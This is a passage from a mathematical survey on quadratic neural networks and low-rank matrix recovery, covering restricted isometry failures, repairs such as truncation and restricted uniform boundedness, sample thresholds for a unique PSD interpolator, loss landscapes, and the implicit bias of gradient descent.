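This problem has a cheap remedy. For the centred measurements xxᵀ − I, the average of M(X) is exactly 2X. Chen and colleagues instead subtract the measurements in pairs, using

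B_i = x_{2i−1}x_{2i−1}ᵀ − x_{2i}x_{2i}ᵀ

with the label y_{2i−1} − y_{2i}. The unwanted means cancel without anyone having to know them, at the cost of halving the number of measurements. Li and colleagues, who keep the original measurements, rescale the weights after each gradient step by an amount that depends on tr S*, and this cancels the trace term exactly.

### A single sample can dominate

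RIP has to hold for every low-rank X, including those that line up with one of the training inputs. Take X = x₁x₁ᵀ/‖x₁‖², which has rank one and Frobenius norm one. Its measurement on the first sample is

x₁ᵀXx₁ = ‖x₁‖⁴/‖x₁‖² = ‖x₁‖²,

which is close to d. For d = 100 its square is about 10,000, so with n = 1,000 this one sample adds about 10 to the average squared measurement. The population value is 2‖X‖²_F + (tr X)² = 3. The other 999 samples are independent of X and contribute about 3 between them, so the average comes out near 13 instead of 3.

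The table gives the same calculation for centred measurements and for a matrix G of independent standard normal entries. For G, we take X to be the rank-one matrix of Frobenius norm one that has the largest inner product with the first measurement.

| Measurement matrix | Population average of the square | Added by the first sample | Grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| xxᵀ | 3 | 10 | d²/n |
| xxᵀ − I | 2 | 9.8 | d²/n |
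| G | 1 | 0.4 | 4d/n |

Centring hardly helps. The matrices xxᵀ and G both have Frobenius norm close to 100, but xxᵀ has only one nonzero singular value, also close to 100, while the largest singular value of G is about 2√d = 20.

Reducing the contribution of x₁ to a tenth of the population value requires d²/n to be at most 0.3, which takes about 33,000 samples. Solving linear equations for all the entries of S* takes only 5,050. So by the time the inputs satisfy RIP with a useful constant, there are already enough samples to find S* without it.

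*ROP* (Cai and Zhang, 2013) proves a version of this for measurements uᵀXv with independent Gaussian vectors u and v. The expected squared measurement there is exactly ‖X‖²_F, with no trace term, so RIP fails only because of the heavy tails. The paper shows that, over all rank-one matrices of Frobenius norm one, the ratio of the largest to the smallest root-mean-square measurement is with high probability at least of order d/√n. Even RIP of rank one therefore requires n of order d². In this model RIP holds on average for any n, even n = 1, so holding on average is not enough.

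The exponent 2 in d² comes from the fourth power of a Gaussian variable. For X = uuᵀ with u a unit vector, the squared measurement is (u·x)⁴. A single sample with (u·x)⁴ > n adds more than 1 to the average, and this happens with probability roughly e^(−√n/2). A proof of RIP has to rule out such a sample for a set of directions u that grows exponentially with d, so √n must exceed a multiple of d. Candès and colleagues had already given the fourth moments as their reason for doubting that RIP holds in phase retrieval.

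Defilippis and colleagues nevertheless replace the centred measurements of a quadratic network with Gaussian ones when they analyse large networks. This is compatible with the lack of RIP, because the replacement only has to preserve the limiting value of typical errors, whereas RIP has to hold for every low-rank matrix.

### Discarding the large measurements

Li and colleagues repair the tails by leaving out the samples that cause the trouble. Their Lemma 5.1 concerns the truncated average

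(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨x_ix_iᵀ, X⟩ x_ix_iᵀ, taken only over samples with |⟨x_ix_iᵀ, X⟩| ≤ R,

with a threshold R that grows like log(1/δ). If n is at least of order d log⁴(d/(qδ))/δ², then with probability at least 1 − q this average differs from 2X + tr(X)I by at most δ‖X‖_* in spectral norm. If X has rank r and spectral norm at most one, the error is at most rδ. In the worked example the measurement of 100 on x₁ lies far above any such threshold, so the first sample drops out.

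The stated threshold is too low for some matrices. If X has r eigenvalues equal to one, a typical measurement is about r. When r is much larger than log(1/δ), the truncation therefore discards nearly every sample. A threshold proportional to ‖X‖_* log(1/δ) avoids this.

The error term can be √r times as large as RIP's, because it contains the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm. Replacing δ by δ/√r compensates for this and gives a sample count of order rd/δ² up to logarithms, the same as for Gaussian measurements. Li and colleagues instead divide δ by r. Their theorem on gradient descent for quadratic networks requires on the order of dr⁵κ⁶ samples up to logarithms, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of S*, compared with dr² for Gaussian measurements and constant κ. They think the dependence on r is probably loose.

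Truncation also changes the training method, since gradient descent now skips every training input on which the student's current output exceeds the threshold. The rescaling step is still necessary because the lemma does not remove the trace term.

### Averaging absolute values

The other main repair keeps all the samples but states the condition in terms of the average absolute measurement instead of the average squared measurement. The sample x₁ that added 10 to the average squared measurement adds only 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the average absolute measurement, whose population value for this X is 1. A single sample adds more than 1 to this average only if (u·x)² exceeds n. The chance of that is roughly e^(−n/2), so n only has to exceed a multiple of d to rule it out in all directions.

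Candès and colleagues used a condition of this kind for phase retrieval, with the nuclear norm as the measure of size. *Low-Rank Positive Semidefinite Matrix Recovery from Corrupted Rank-One Measurements* (2016) quotes a lemma that if n ≥ 20d/δ², then with high probability the average absolute measurement of every PSD matrix, of whatever rank, is within a factor 1 ± δ of its nuclear norm. Measurements of a PSD matrix are never negative, so their average absolute value is the matrix's inner product with (1/n) Σᵢ x_ix_iᵀ. Once n is much larger than d, this sum is close to the identity, and the inner product is close to the matrix's trace, which equals its nuclear norm. But the student's error S − S* is usually not PSD, so the lemma does not control the test error.

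Chen and colleagues show that, for other matrices, neither the nuclear norm nor the Frobenius norm determines the size of the average absolute measurement when the raw measurement matrices xxᵀ are used. Let X₁ have r nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, and let X₂ have r/2 eigenvalues equal to 1, r/2 equal to −1, and the rest zero. Both matrices have nuclear norm r and Frobenius norm √r. The average absolute measurement is of order r for X₁ but only √r for X₂, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel in X₂.

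Taking differences of pairs solves this too. Chen and colleagues prove that once n exceeds a constant times rd, the average of |⟨B_i, X⟩| lies between two fixed multiples of ‖X‖_F for every X of rank at most r. Their result covers inputs with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1 whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian and whose fourth moment is greater than one. Cai and Zhang independently proposed the same kind of condition under the name restricted uniform boundedness. It requires constants C₁ and C₂ such that

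C₁‖X‖_F ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |⟨A_i, X⟩| ≤ C₂‖X‖_F

for all X of rank at most k. They prove it for the measurements uᵀXv once n is at least a constant times kd.

These constants need not be close to one, so the condition is weaker than RIP with a small δ, but it still suffices for recovery. Suppose S has the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the data, and let H = S − S*. We can split H into a part H₀ of rank at most 2r and a remainder, perpendicular to it, whose nuclear norm is at most that of H₀. We sort the singular values of the remainder in decreasing order and cut it into blocks of rank K. The Frobenius norms of all blocks after the first add up to at most √(2r/K)‖H₀‖_F. Since every measurement of H is zero, H₀ plus the first block must have the same average absolute measurement as the sum of the other blocks. The first average is at least C₁‖H₀‖_F, and the second is at most C₂√(2r/K)‖H₀‖_F.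 If K is larger than 2r(C₂/C₁)², this is possible only for H = 0. For example, if C₂/C₁ = 5, the condition must hold at rank just above 52r, which only increases the constant in the sample count.

With this kind of argument, Chen and colleagues prove that trace minimisation over PSD matrices recovers every S* of rank r from a constant times rd samples. If S* has rank above r, the error is at most a constant times the nuclear norm of the difference between S* and its best rank-r approximation, divided by √r. They note that their proof does not use the PSD constraint, so nuclear-norm minimisation over all symmetric matrices also works. Recovery in the earlier 2×2 example did depend on that constraint, but the measurements there were two single entries, not random inputs. Cai and Zhang prove that the same number of samples, up to a constant, is enough for symmetric matrices and Gaussian inputs.

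The proofs do not give useful values for the constants, but Cai and Zhang estimated them by simulation for 100×100 matrices of rank 5. Nuclear-norm minimisation succeeded reliably from slightly fewer than 5rd = 2,500 rank-one measurements uᵀXv, and from about 4.5rd = 2,250 Gaussian measurements. Rank-one measurements satisfy RIP only when n is of order d² = 10,000, but in these simulations they required only roughly a tenth more samples than Gaussian ones.

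The requirement of a fourth moment greater than one excludes inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. For such inputs x_j² = 1, so xᵀSx depends on the diagonal of S only through its sum, and no method can recover the individual diagonal entries. This does not hurt prediction on new inputs of the same kind, because their outputs also depend on the diagonal only through its sum.

Restricted uniform boundedness is also used outside quadratic networks. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) relies on it to recover the parameters of an attention mechanism, a component of language models, from the mechanism's outputs on chosen inputs.

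### When a lower bound is enough

Both failures of RIP make the average squared measurement too large. The trace term adds (tr X)², which is never negative, and a sample that lines up with X adds a large positive number. Neither can hide an error from the training data. Kueng and colleagues build their proof on this and use only the lower half of the RIP inequality. They show that if n is at least a constant times rd, then with high probability

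(1/n) Σᵢ ⟨x_ix_iᵀ, Y⟩² ≥ c

for a fixed c > 0 and every Y of Frobenius norm one that points from some matrix of rank at most r towards matrices whose nuclear norm is no larger.

Their proof first bounds the measurements of a single Y. For real Gaussian inputs, the expected squared measurement is at least 2, and the squared measurement fluctuates little enough that each sample's measurement exceeds a fixed size with at least a fixed probability. The square root of the sum of squares is therefore at least a constant times √n. To cover all Y at once, the proof subtracts a term that measures how well Y can adapt to the particular inputs. This term is at most ‖Y‖_* times the spectral norm of n^(-1/2) Σ ε_i x_i x_iᵀ, where the ε_i are random signs. The nuclear norm is at most 2√r and the spectral norm is of order √d, so the lower bound remains of order √n once n exceeds a large enough multiple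 of rd.

It follows that a single random draw of a constant times rd measurements is enough for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover every rank-r matrix. If the labels contain noise with ℓ2 norm at most η, the Frobenius error of the estimate is at most a constant times η/√n. Kueng and colleagues prove this for complex and real Gaussian inputs, and for trace minimisation over PSD matrices.

Gradient descent cannot rely on the lower bound alone, because its steps use M(X) itself. A few very large measurements can move M(X) away from X even when the training error is a good indicator of whether S is correct, which is why Li and colleagues truncate. *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025) replaces RIP with a weaker condition, a restricted lower isometry for targets of rank one, and shows that Gaussian inputs satisfy it once n is at least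 a constant times d log d.

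## When fitting the data already determines the matrix

Restricted isometry and its substitutes constrain only low-rank students, but a student at least as wide as the input dimension can represent a PSD matrix of any rank. If S* is the only such matrix that fits the training labels, every method that reaches zero training error finds it, so the usual argument that training picks a low-rank matrix is unnecessary. For a quadratic network with a narrow teacher, S* becomes the only fit with on the order of rd samples, provided that all output weights are positive and the network cannot shift its output by a constant.

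### Identifying any teacher

Suppose the labels have no noise, and let H = S − S* as before. The student fits sample i if and only if x_iᵀHx_i = 0. If the matrices x_ix_iᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices, only H = 0 satisfies all these equations. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, prove that the matrices from d(d + 1)/2 independent inputs span this space with probability one, for any input distribution that has a density. One can check this condition before training, and it does not depend on the student's width.

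With fewer samples there is a nonzero symmetric matrix M with x_iᵀMx_i = 0 for every i, and S* + tM fits the data for every t. Whether a network can represent S* + tM depends on the eigenvalues of that matrix. If S* has full rank, its eigenvalues are all positive, so S* + tM stays PSD for small t. We can choose the sign of M so that it has a negative eigenvalue and then increase t until the smallest eigenvalue of S* + tM reaches zero. The resulting matrix is singular, so it is at least λ_min(S*) away from S* in Frobenius norm, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. For standard normal inputs, the formula 2‖H‖²_F + (tr H)² then gives a test error of at least 2λ_min(S*)². Gamarnik and colleagues prove a similar bound for inputs with independent mean-zero coordinates, replacing the factor 2 with the smaller of μ₄ − μ₂² and 2μ₂², where μ₂ and μ₄ are the second and fourth moments of a coordinate.

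The bound is usually far too low. For S* = I and d = 100 it equals 2, while the labels have variance 200. If the eigenvalues of M are spread like those of a large random symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues of H lie between −1 and 1 with mean square 1/4, and the test error is about 2 · 100/4 = 50.

The construction fails for a teacher with fewer than d units, because S* then has zero eigenvalues and the bound is zero. If the teacher's output doesn't change along a direction u, then S*u = 0 and uᵀ(S* + tM)u = t uᵀMu, so a negative value of uᵀMu rules out S* + tM for every t > 0. With d = 100 and r = 5, M has to be nonnegative on a 95-dimensional space of such directions, which is true of few symmetric matrices. Gamarnik and colleagues extend their result to unequal positive output weights, but their statement of the extension omits the full-rank condition, which it needs for the same reason.

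They also point out that zero training error does not guarantee a small test error in the setting of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, who proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error for full-rank teachers when n lies between d and a small constant times d². That range is below d(d + 1)/2, so some of the networks that fit the data have a large test error.

### Narrow teachers

The narrowest teacher has no units, so S* = 0 and every label is zero. The student's output is a sum of squares, and squares cannot cancel each other. To fit the labels, each hidden unit must therefore output zero on every training input, so its weight vector must be perpendicular to all of them. If d of the inputs are linearly independent, all the weights must be zero, so d such samples are enough to determine the matrix.

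For a teacher of rank r, a constant times rd samples are enough to determine the matrix. Kabanava, Kueng and colleagues (2015) prove in *Stable low-rank matrix recovery via null space properties* that, with high probability, a single draw of that many rank-one measurements makes every S* of rank at most r the only PSD matrix consistent with its labels. Their theorem is for complex Gaussian measurement vectors. It generalises rank-one results by Demanet and Hand and by Candès and Li, who had shown that phase retrieval does not need the trace minimisation in PhaseLift.

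The proof idea combines two facts. Let C = (1/n) Σ x_ix_iᵀ be the average of the measurement matrices. Every interpolator has the same inner product with C, namely the average label, so ⟨C, H⟩ = 0. When n is much larger than d, C is close to the identity, which means that all interpolators have nearly the same trace. The other fact concerns the nuclear norm. From order rd samples on, the measurements have a property slightly stronger than the success of nuclear-norm minimisation: for some constant K, every S that fits the data satisfies

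‖H‖_* ≤ K(‖S‖_* − ‖S*‖_*).

For PSD matrices the difference on the right is tr H. Because ⟨C, H⟩ = 0, we can write tr H as ⟨I − C, H⟩, which is at most ‖I − C‖‖H‖_*, where ‖I − C‖ is the largest singular value of I − C. Together,

‖H‖_* ≤ K‖I − C‖‖H‖_*.

If K‖I − C‖ < 1, this implies H = 0. For K = 3 and large d, about 42d samples bring ‖I − C‖ below 1/3, so for all but the smallest r, the condition on the nuclear norm determines how many samples are necessary.

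Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev (2018), in *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing*, make the trace step exact. They take a combination B = Σ φ_iA_i of the measurement matrices that is positive definite (all eigenvalues positive), factor it as B = VVᵀ, and replace S by Y = VᵀSV. Then tr Y = ⟨B, S⟩ = Σ φ_iy_i, which depends only on the data, so all PSD interpolators have the same nuclear norm in the new coordinates. If nuclear-norm minimisation has a unique solution there, only one PSD interpolator exists, because any other would have a strictly larger nuclear norm. Their theorem uses full-rank measurement matrices, each a sum of more than d + 1 matrices zzᵀ with Gaussian z. For a network, this means each label is the sum of the teacher's outputs on more than d + 1 inputs, so the theorem does not directly cover ordinary training examples.

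Roddenberry and colleagues prove that, for real inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, a student of any width p ≥ r that fits C·rd labels, for some constant C, has S = S*, however it was trained. Gaussian inputs are equivalent, since dividing each label by ‖x‖² converts one case into the other. They acknowledge that Kabanava and colleagues had already proved a stronger version of their main theorem.

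Roddenberry and colleagues illustrate the result with a 16×16 greyscale image, treated as a vector w with 256 entries, and 2,560 measurements (w·x_i)². A symmetric 256×256 matrix has 32,896 free entries, so there are about 13 unknowns per equation. Starting from the zero matrix, they project onto the set of matrices that fit the data, which favours a small Frobenius norm. The leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix resembles the image but is very noisy. When they also require the matrix to be PSD, without any penalty on rank or trace, the leading eigenvector is nearly identical to the original image.

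Small training errors are also informative. The bound of Kabanava and colleagues implies that for every PSD matrix S and every S* of rank at most r,

‖S − S*‖_F ≤ constant × (the root-mean-square difference between the outputs of S and S* on the training inputs).

RIP gave a guarantee of this kind only when both S and S* had low rank. In this bound, S can have full rank, and only the teacher has to be narrow. If S* is only approximately of rank r, the bound has an extra term proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S* after the largest r, divided by √r.

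The theorem of Li and colleagues on gradient descent for quadratic networks requires at least as many samples, up to constants, as are needed for the data to determine the matrix uniquely. With that much data, gradient descent may well be biased towards low rank, but any other method that fits the labels would generalise equally well, so the bias is not needed to explain the generalisation.

### Why centring changes the count

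Erba and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. In their setting, many PSD matrices fit the data until the number of samples n reaches about d²/4, even when the teacher is very narrow. For d = 100 and r = 1, that is 2,500 samples instead of a few hundred.

The same number appears for symmetric measurement matrices with independent Gaussian entries. *Regularization-free estimation in trace regression with symmetric positive semidefinite matrices* (Slawski, Li and Hein, 2015) shows that if n is below d(d + 1)/4 by any fixed percentage, then with high probability there is a nonzero PSD matrix Δ whose measurements are all zero. Then S* + tΔ fits the data for every t > 0, so the test error of an interpolator can be arbitrarily large, whatever the rank of S*.

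The threshold is half the number of free entries because of the shape of the set of PSD matrices. This set is a cone, meaning that multiplying a PSD matrix by a positive number gives another one. The size of a cone is measured by its statistical dimension, which for a linear subspace is the ordinary dimension. In a space of dimension D, the solutions of n random linear equations typically meet a cone outside the origin if n is below its statistical dimension, and only at the origin if n is above it. The statistical dimensions of a cone and its polar cone (the vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every vector in the cone) add up to D. The polar cone of the PSD matrices is the set of their negatives, which has the same size, so each has statistical dimension D/2 = d(d + 1)/4.

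For a quadratic network the difference comes from centring, and we can see it by looking at one matrix Δ. Its centred measurements are zero exactly when

x_iᵀΔx_i = tr Δ for every i.

Adding Δ to S* therefore leaves all centred labels unchanged. But it raises every plain label by tr Δ, which is positive, so a single plain sample rules Δ out. In terms of the proof above, the plain matrices xxᵀ fix the trace of S because they average to nearly I. The centred matrices average to nearly zero, so they do not fix it.

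Giving the learner tr S* along with the centred labels makes up for this. Every PSD interpolator with this trace has the same nuclear norm as S*, and once there are order rd samples, S* is the unique solution of nuclear-norm minimisation. So S* is the only PSD interpolator with this trace.

A plain network with a trainable bias is equivalent, so it has the same ambiguity. The network with matrix S* + tΔ and bias −t tr Δ fits every plain label of the teacher. Adding this one trainable parameter therefore raises the number of samples needed for fitting to imply generalising from order rd to order d². The paired differences of Chen and colleagues have the same side effect, because Δ gives the same output on both members of each pair. With centred data, paired differences or a bias, a preference for low rank or small trace still matters, because many interpolators with a large trace remain.

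Slawski and colleagues give a condition that explains when positivity helps. Some linear combination of the measurement matrices, suitably normalised, must have eigenvalues that are bounded away from zero and not too unequal. Plain Gaussian inputs satisfy this with equal weights on all the samples once n exceeds a moderate multiple of d. For Gaussian measurement matrices, no combination is positive definite until n reaches about d²/4. Below that, there is a nonzero PSD matrix Δ whose measurements are all zero, so its inner product with every combination is zero, but its inner product with a positive definite matrix would have to be positive.

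### Ellipsoid fitting

If Δ is positive definite, the points x with xᵀΔx = 1 form an ellipsoid centred at the origin, whose half-axes have lengths 1/√λ for the eigenvalues λ of Δ. Once Δ is rescaled to have trace one, the equation x_iᵀΔx_i = tr Δ means that all the training inputs lie on this ellipsoid. Finding when centred data leave room for an extra Δ is therefore the ellipsoid fitting problem, which is to determine whether some ellipsoid centred at the origin passes through all of n random points in d dimensions. (The condition on the trace removes only one degree of freedom.) Erba and colleagues cite work by Maillard and Bandeira that puts the threshold at n = d²/4, in a version that allows approximate fits.

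Below the threshold of d²/4 samples, a centred network of width at least d can fit any labels, including pure noise. The label vectors that PSD matrices can produce form a cone. Slawski and colleagues note that this cone is the whole n-dimensional space when a nonzero Δ produces the zero vector, except in a boundary case that they conjecture has probability zero. Above the threshold the network can no longer fit pure noise, so random labels give the same threshold as ellipsoid fitting.

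By contrast, a plain network without a bias can fit up to about d²/4 samples when every label is 1, since this is the ellipsoid fitting problem, but it cannot fit even one negative label.

### A conjectured formula for every width

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, proposed an exact threshold for the number of samples at which the teacher becomes the only PSD interpolator:

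n = d(r + 1) − r(r + 1)/2 for r < d.

They obtained the formula by counting. S must be PSD on the d − r directions that the teacher ignores. Treating the (d − r)×(d − r) block for these directions as diagonal removes its (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 off-diagonal entries from the d(d + 1)/2 free entries of S, which leaves the formula. For r = 0 this gives n = d, which is correct. For larger r the count is doubtful, because the basis in which the block is diagonal depends on the unknown S. They call the argument nonrigorous. The formula exceeds the number of free parameters of a rank-r matrix, rd − r(r − 1)/2, by only d − r.

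For one hidden unit, they prove that as d grows, the chance that the teacher is the only interpolator tends to zero if n/d is at most 2 and stays positive if it is above 2. The proof uses the fact that with one hidden unit, H can have at most one negative eigenvalue. If it has one, with eigenvector v, and we flip the sign of the inputs that point away from v, then the equations x_iᵀHx_i = 0 imply that all the inputs lie on the surface of an elliptical cone around v. Each input must then be an edge of the convex cone that the inputs generate. But by a classical result of Cover and Efron, a cone generated by n random vectors has on average only about 2d edges once n exceeds 2d, so some inputs would lie inside it.

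This last step has a gap. The signs depend on v, which depends on the data, so the proof would have to rule out every possible pattern of signs, not just a typical one. The simulations do not settle the matter. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used gradient descent to estimate thresholds of 1.6d, 1.8d, 2.2d and 2.4d for d = 4, 8, 16 and 32, while the formula gives between 1.75d and 1.97d. The estimates rise above the prediction as d grows, although the 95 per cent interval for d = 32, from 2.0 to 2.8, nearly reaches it. For wider teachers, the tested dimensions were too small to tell much. With d = 8 and r = 4, for example, the formula gives 30 samples, and 36 are enough for any teacher.

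Erba and colleagues reject the conjecture for teachers whose width is proportional to d. For large d, the conjectured formula becomes n/d² = r/d − (r/d)²/2, which falls below 1/4 for narrow teachers. They argue that this is too low because even random labels can be fitted when n/d² is below 1/4. But that limit applies to their centred measurements, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues used uncentred ones. With uncentred measurements, the teacher can be the only interpolator well below d²/4 samples, as the theorem of Kabanava and colleagues shows for small r/d, so the argument does not refute the conjecture in its own setting.

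For r below about 0.29d, where the formula gives fewer than d²/4 samples, plain data cannot identify the teacher from fewer samples than trace minimisation needs on centred data. If n is below d²/4 and minimising the trace over PSD matrices fails to recover S* from centred data, then some other PSD matrix S₁ has the same centred labels as S* and a trace no larger than tr S*. A matrix Δ as above also exists, and adding a suitable multiple of it to S₁ raises the trace to exactly tr S*. The sum has the same centred labels and trace as S*, and therefore the same plain labels. It could equal S* only if Δ were confined to the teacher's r directions, which r(r + 1)/2 samples rule out.

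Erba and colleagues computed that number. It is about 3·r·d when r/d is small, three times what the conjecture allows. The table gives the large-d values for d = 100 and r = 20.

| | Samples |
|---|---|
| Free parameters of a rank-20 symmetric matrix | 1,810 |
| Conjectured threshold for plain data | 1,890 |
| Ellipsoid fitting, random labels on centred data | 2,500 |
| Trace minimisation recovers S* from centred data | about 2,560 |
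| S* is the only PSD interpolator of centred data | 3,400 |
| S* is the only symmetric interpolator | 5,050 |

With 2,000 plain samples, the conjecture predicts a single interpolator, but there are others. The true threshold for plain data is probably close to the value for trace minimisation, because plain data fix the trace almost exactly. The limit of 3·r·d suggests, but does not prove, that a teacher with one unit needs about 3d samples, not 2d.

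### Label noise

When labels contain noise, there may be no PSD matrix that fits them. In the setting of Erba and colleagues, exact fits exist up to a threshold number of samples, which falls as the noise grows. For r = 0.2d, the threshold drops from 0.34d² for very weak noise to 0.25d², the value for random labels. Above the threshold, a single PSD matrix minimises the training error, and the minimum is positive.

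With plain data and a narrow teacher, noise causes limited error even without a penalty. Kabanava and colleagues show that, once n exceeds a constant times rd, the PSD matrix with the smallest training error differs from S* in Frobenius norm by at most a constant times the root-mean-square noise. The same bound holds for any PSD matrix that fits the noisy labels exactly, if there is one. The bound allows for the worst possible noise, so it does not improve with more samples.

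Slawski and colleagues tested random noise of standard deviation 0.1, with d = 50, teachers of rank 1 to 10 and between 600 and 1,400 plain measurements. They compared PSD least squares, which has no tuning parameter, with methods that also penalise or minimise the trace, tuning the parameter of those methods on a separate validation set of n samples. The errors were similar in most cases. For the larger ranks, PSD least squares needed slightly more samples to match the other methods.

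### Output weights of both signs

All the results for narrow teachers depend on positive output weights. For example, when d = 2 and the teacher is zero, a network with positive output weights can fit the labels at (1, 0) and (0, 1) only if its weights are zero. But if one unit has weights (1, 1) and output weight +1, and another has weights (1, −1) and output weight −1, the network computes (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂. This is zero on both training inputs, but scaling up the weights makes the error arbitrarily large wherever x₁ and x₂ are both nonzero.

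A network with at least d units of each sign can represent every symmetric matrix, so its interpolators form an unbounded set whenever n is below d(d + 1)/2, whatever the teacher's rank. The noisy image in Roddenberry and colleagues' example comes from such a set. In that example, a signed network would need 32,896 samples to guarantee that fitting the labels gives the right answer. With fewer, the result depends on which interpolator the training method selects.

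## What gradient descent finds

The training error is convex in the matrix S = WᵀW but not in the weights W, which gradient descent updates. Gradient descent could therefore stall at weights that do not minimise the training error, though this does not happen when the student is at least as wide as the input dimension. When many matrices fit the labels exactly, as with output weights of both signs or with centred data below about d²/4 samples, the one gradient descent reaches depends on the size of the starting weights. Theorists disagree about what rule determines it.

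### Wide students have no bad local minima

A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no nearby setting improves on. It is spurious if another setting has a lower error. For p ≥ d, the training error of a quadratic network has no spurious local minima.

Let F(S) be the training error as a function of S, and let G be its gradient, the symmetric matrix

G = (2/n) Σᵢ (x_iᵀSx_i − y_i) x_ix_iᵀ.

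Changing W to W + D changes S by WᵀD + DᵀW + DᵀD, so the error changes by 2⟨WG, D⟩ to first order. At a local minimum this first-order change is zero for every D, so WG = 0.

If W has rank d, then WG = 0 forces G = 0, and a convex function with zero gradient is at its minimum. If W has lower rank, its rank is also below p, so some unit vector q satisfies qᵀW = 0. Take D = t·quᵀ, where u is any vector of length one and t is small. Then WᵀD = 0, so S changes by exactly t²uuᵀ, as if the network had gained a hidden unit with weights tu. The error changes by t²uᵀGu plus terms of order t⁴. At a local minimum it cannot fall, so uᵀGu ≥ 0 for every u, and G is PSD. Because F is convex, every PSD matrix S′ satisfies

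F(S′) ≥ F(S) + ⟨G, S′⟩ − ⟨G, S⟩.

⟨G, S⟩ = 0 because WG = 0, and ⟨G, S′⟩ ≥ 0 because G and S′ are both PSD. So no PSD matrix has a lower error than S.

The same steps show that every other point with zero gradient is a strict saddle, meaning that the error curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. However, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) point out in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* that escaping one can take exponentially many steps in the worst case.

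*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves the result for p ≥ d with any data set, with or without weight decay, and for any twice-differentiable convex loss. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues had earlier proved it for the squared loss under narrower conditions. When all output weights had the same sign, they required p ≥ d, labels from a full-rank teacher, and n between d and a small constant times d². When at least d output weights were positive and at least d were negative, they allowed any data. The proof above also covers this mixed-sign case, because G must be PSD for the positive units and −G must be PSD for the negative units, so G = 0.

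Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, let training change the output weights as well. They prove that for p ≥ 2d + 1 and the squared loss there are no spurious valleys. A spurious valley is a connected region of weights, all with error below some level, that contains no global minimum. Without such valleys, a path on which the error never rises leads from any starting point to a global minimum. Gradient descent need not follow that path, so the result does not guarantee that it reaches one. They expect a more involved proof would lower the width to p ≥ d.

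### Students narrower than the input

For p < d, the proof still covers every local minimum at which W has rank below p, so any local minimum that is not global must have linearly independent weight vectors.

Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor local minimum when the student has a single hidden unit, even with d = 2. Suppose the teacher's matrix is diagonal with entries 6 and 3, so that the labels are 6 at (1, 0), 3 at (0, 1), and 9 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The best single unit has weights (√8, 0). It outputs 8, 0, 8 and 8, and its squared errors add up to 15. The weights (0, √7) are also a local minimum, with outputs 0, 7, 7 and 7 and a total squared error of 60. Every path from the second point to the first passes through weights with a total of at least 96, so gradient descent with small steps cannot reach the first from the second. If the student has a second unit, it can improve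 on the weights (0, √7). Its outputs at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) are all too low there, so giving the new unit small weights along the first coordinate reduces the error.

Venturi and colleagues prove that for every width up to d − 1, some data distribution produces such valleys, and the error gap can be made arbitrarily large. A random start lands in a bad valley with positive probability. These are worst-case distributions, and typical data may be easier.

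When samples are few, a width well below d can still be enough to rule out bad local minima. Du and Lee add a tiny random term ⟨C, S⟩ to the objective, where C is a random PSD matrix, and prove that if p(p + 1)/2 > n, every local minimum of the new objective is global. For n = 1,000, 45 units are enough, whatever the input dimension. At a local minimum with p independent weight vectors, the gradient with respect to S would have to send all p vectors to zero, which imposes p(p + 1)/2 conditions on a symmetric matrix. The gradient can vary only through the n training errors, and for almost every C, no values of these errors satisfy all the conditions. So W has rank below p, and the earlier argument applies.

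The restricted isometry property (RIP) also gives a guarantee. According to Ma, Lavaei and Sojoudi (2023), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Tensor Optimization*, the loss of a student exactly as wide as the teacher has no spurious local minima if the measurements satisfy RIP of rank 2r with a constant below ½, and there are counterexamples for constants of ½ or more. Quadratic networks with Gaussian inputs meet such a condition only once n is of order d².

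### The nuclear-norm conjecture

A student with p ≥ d and noiseless labels can thus reach zero training error. When several matrices achieve this, the outcome depends on how training moves through them. If one ran gradient descent on S itself, starting from zero and ignoring the PSD constraint, every step would add a combination of the measurement matrices. The result would be the interpolator with the smallest Frobenius norm, the same one that kernel ridge regression finds as its penalty vanishes. Gradient descent on W instead multiplies. With constants absorbed into the step size η, each step replaces W by

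W(I − ηM(S − S*)),

where M(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨A_i, X⟩A_i as before. Small weights therefore grow exponentially, at different rates in different directions, and the fastest directions can fit the data before the others have become noticeable.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* that gradient descent finds the PSD interpolator with the smallest nuclear norm when the student has p = d and a full-rank start. The conjecture applies in the limit where the step size goes to zero first and the scale of the starting weights second, and it assumes that the result converges to a matrix that fits the data exactly.

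With one measurement, let A be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, let the label be 2, and start from S = αI. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero, and the diagonal entries become αe^{4s} and αe^{2s}, where s grows until 2S₁₁ + S₂₂ = 2. For α = 10⁻⁴ this gives S₁₁ ≈ 0.995 and S₂₂ ≈ 0.01. As α shrinks, S tends to the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, which has the smallest trace of any positive semidefinite matrix that fits the label. Gradient descent directly on S, starting from zero, would end with diagonal entries 0.8 and 0.4.

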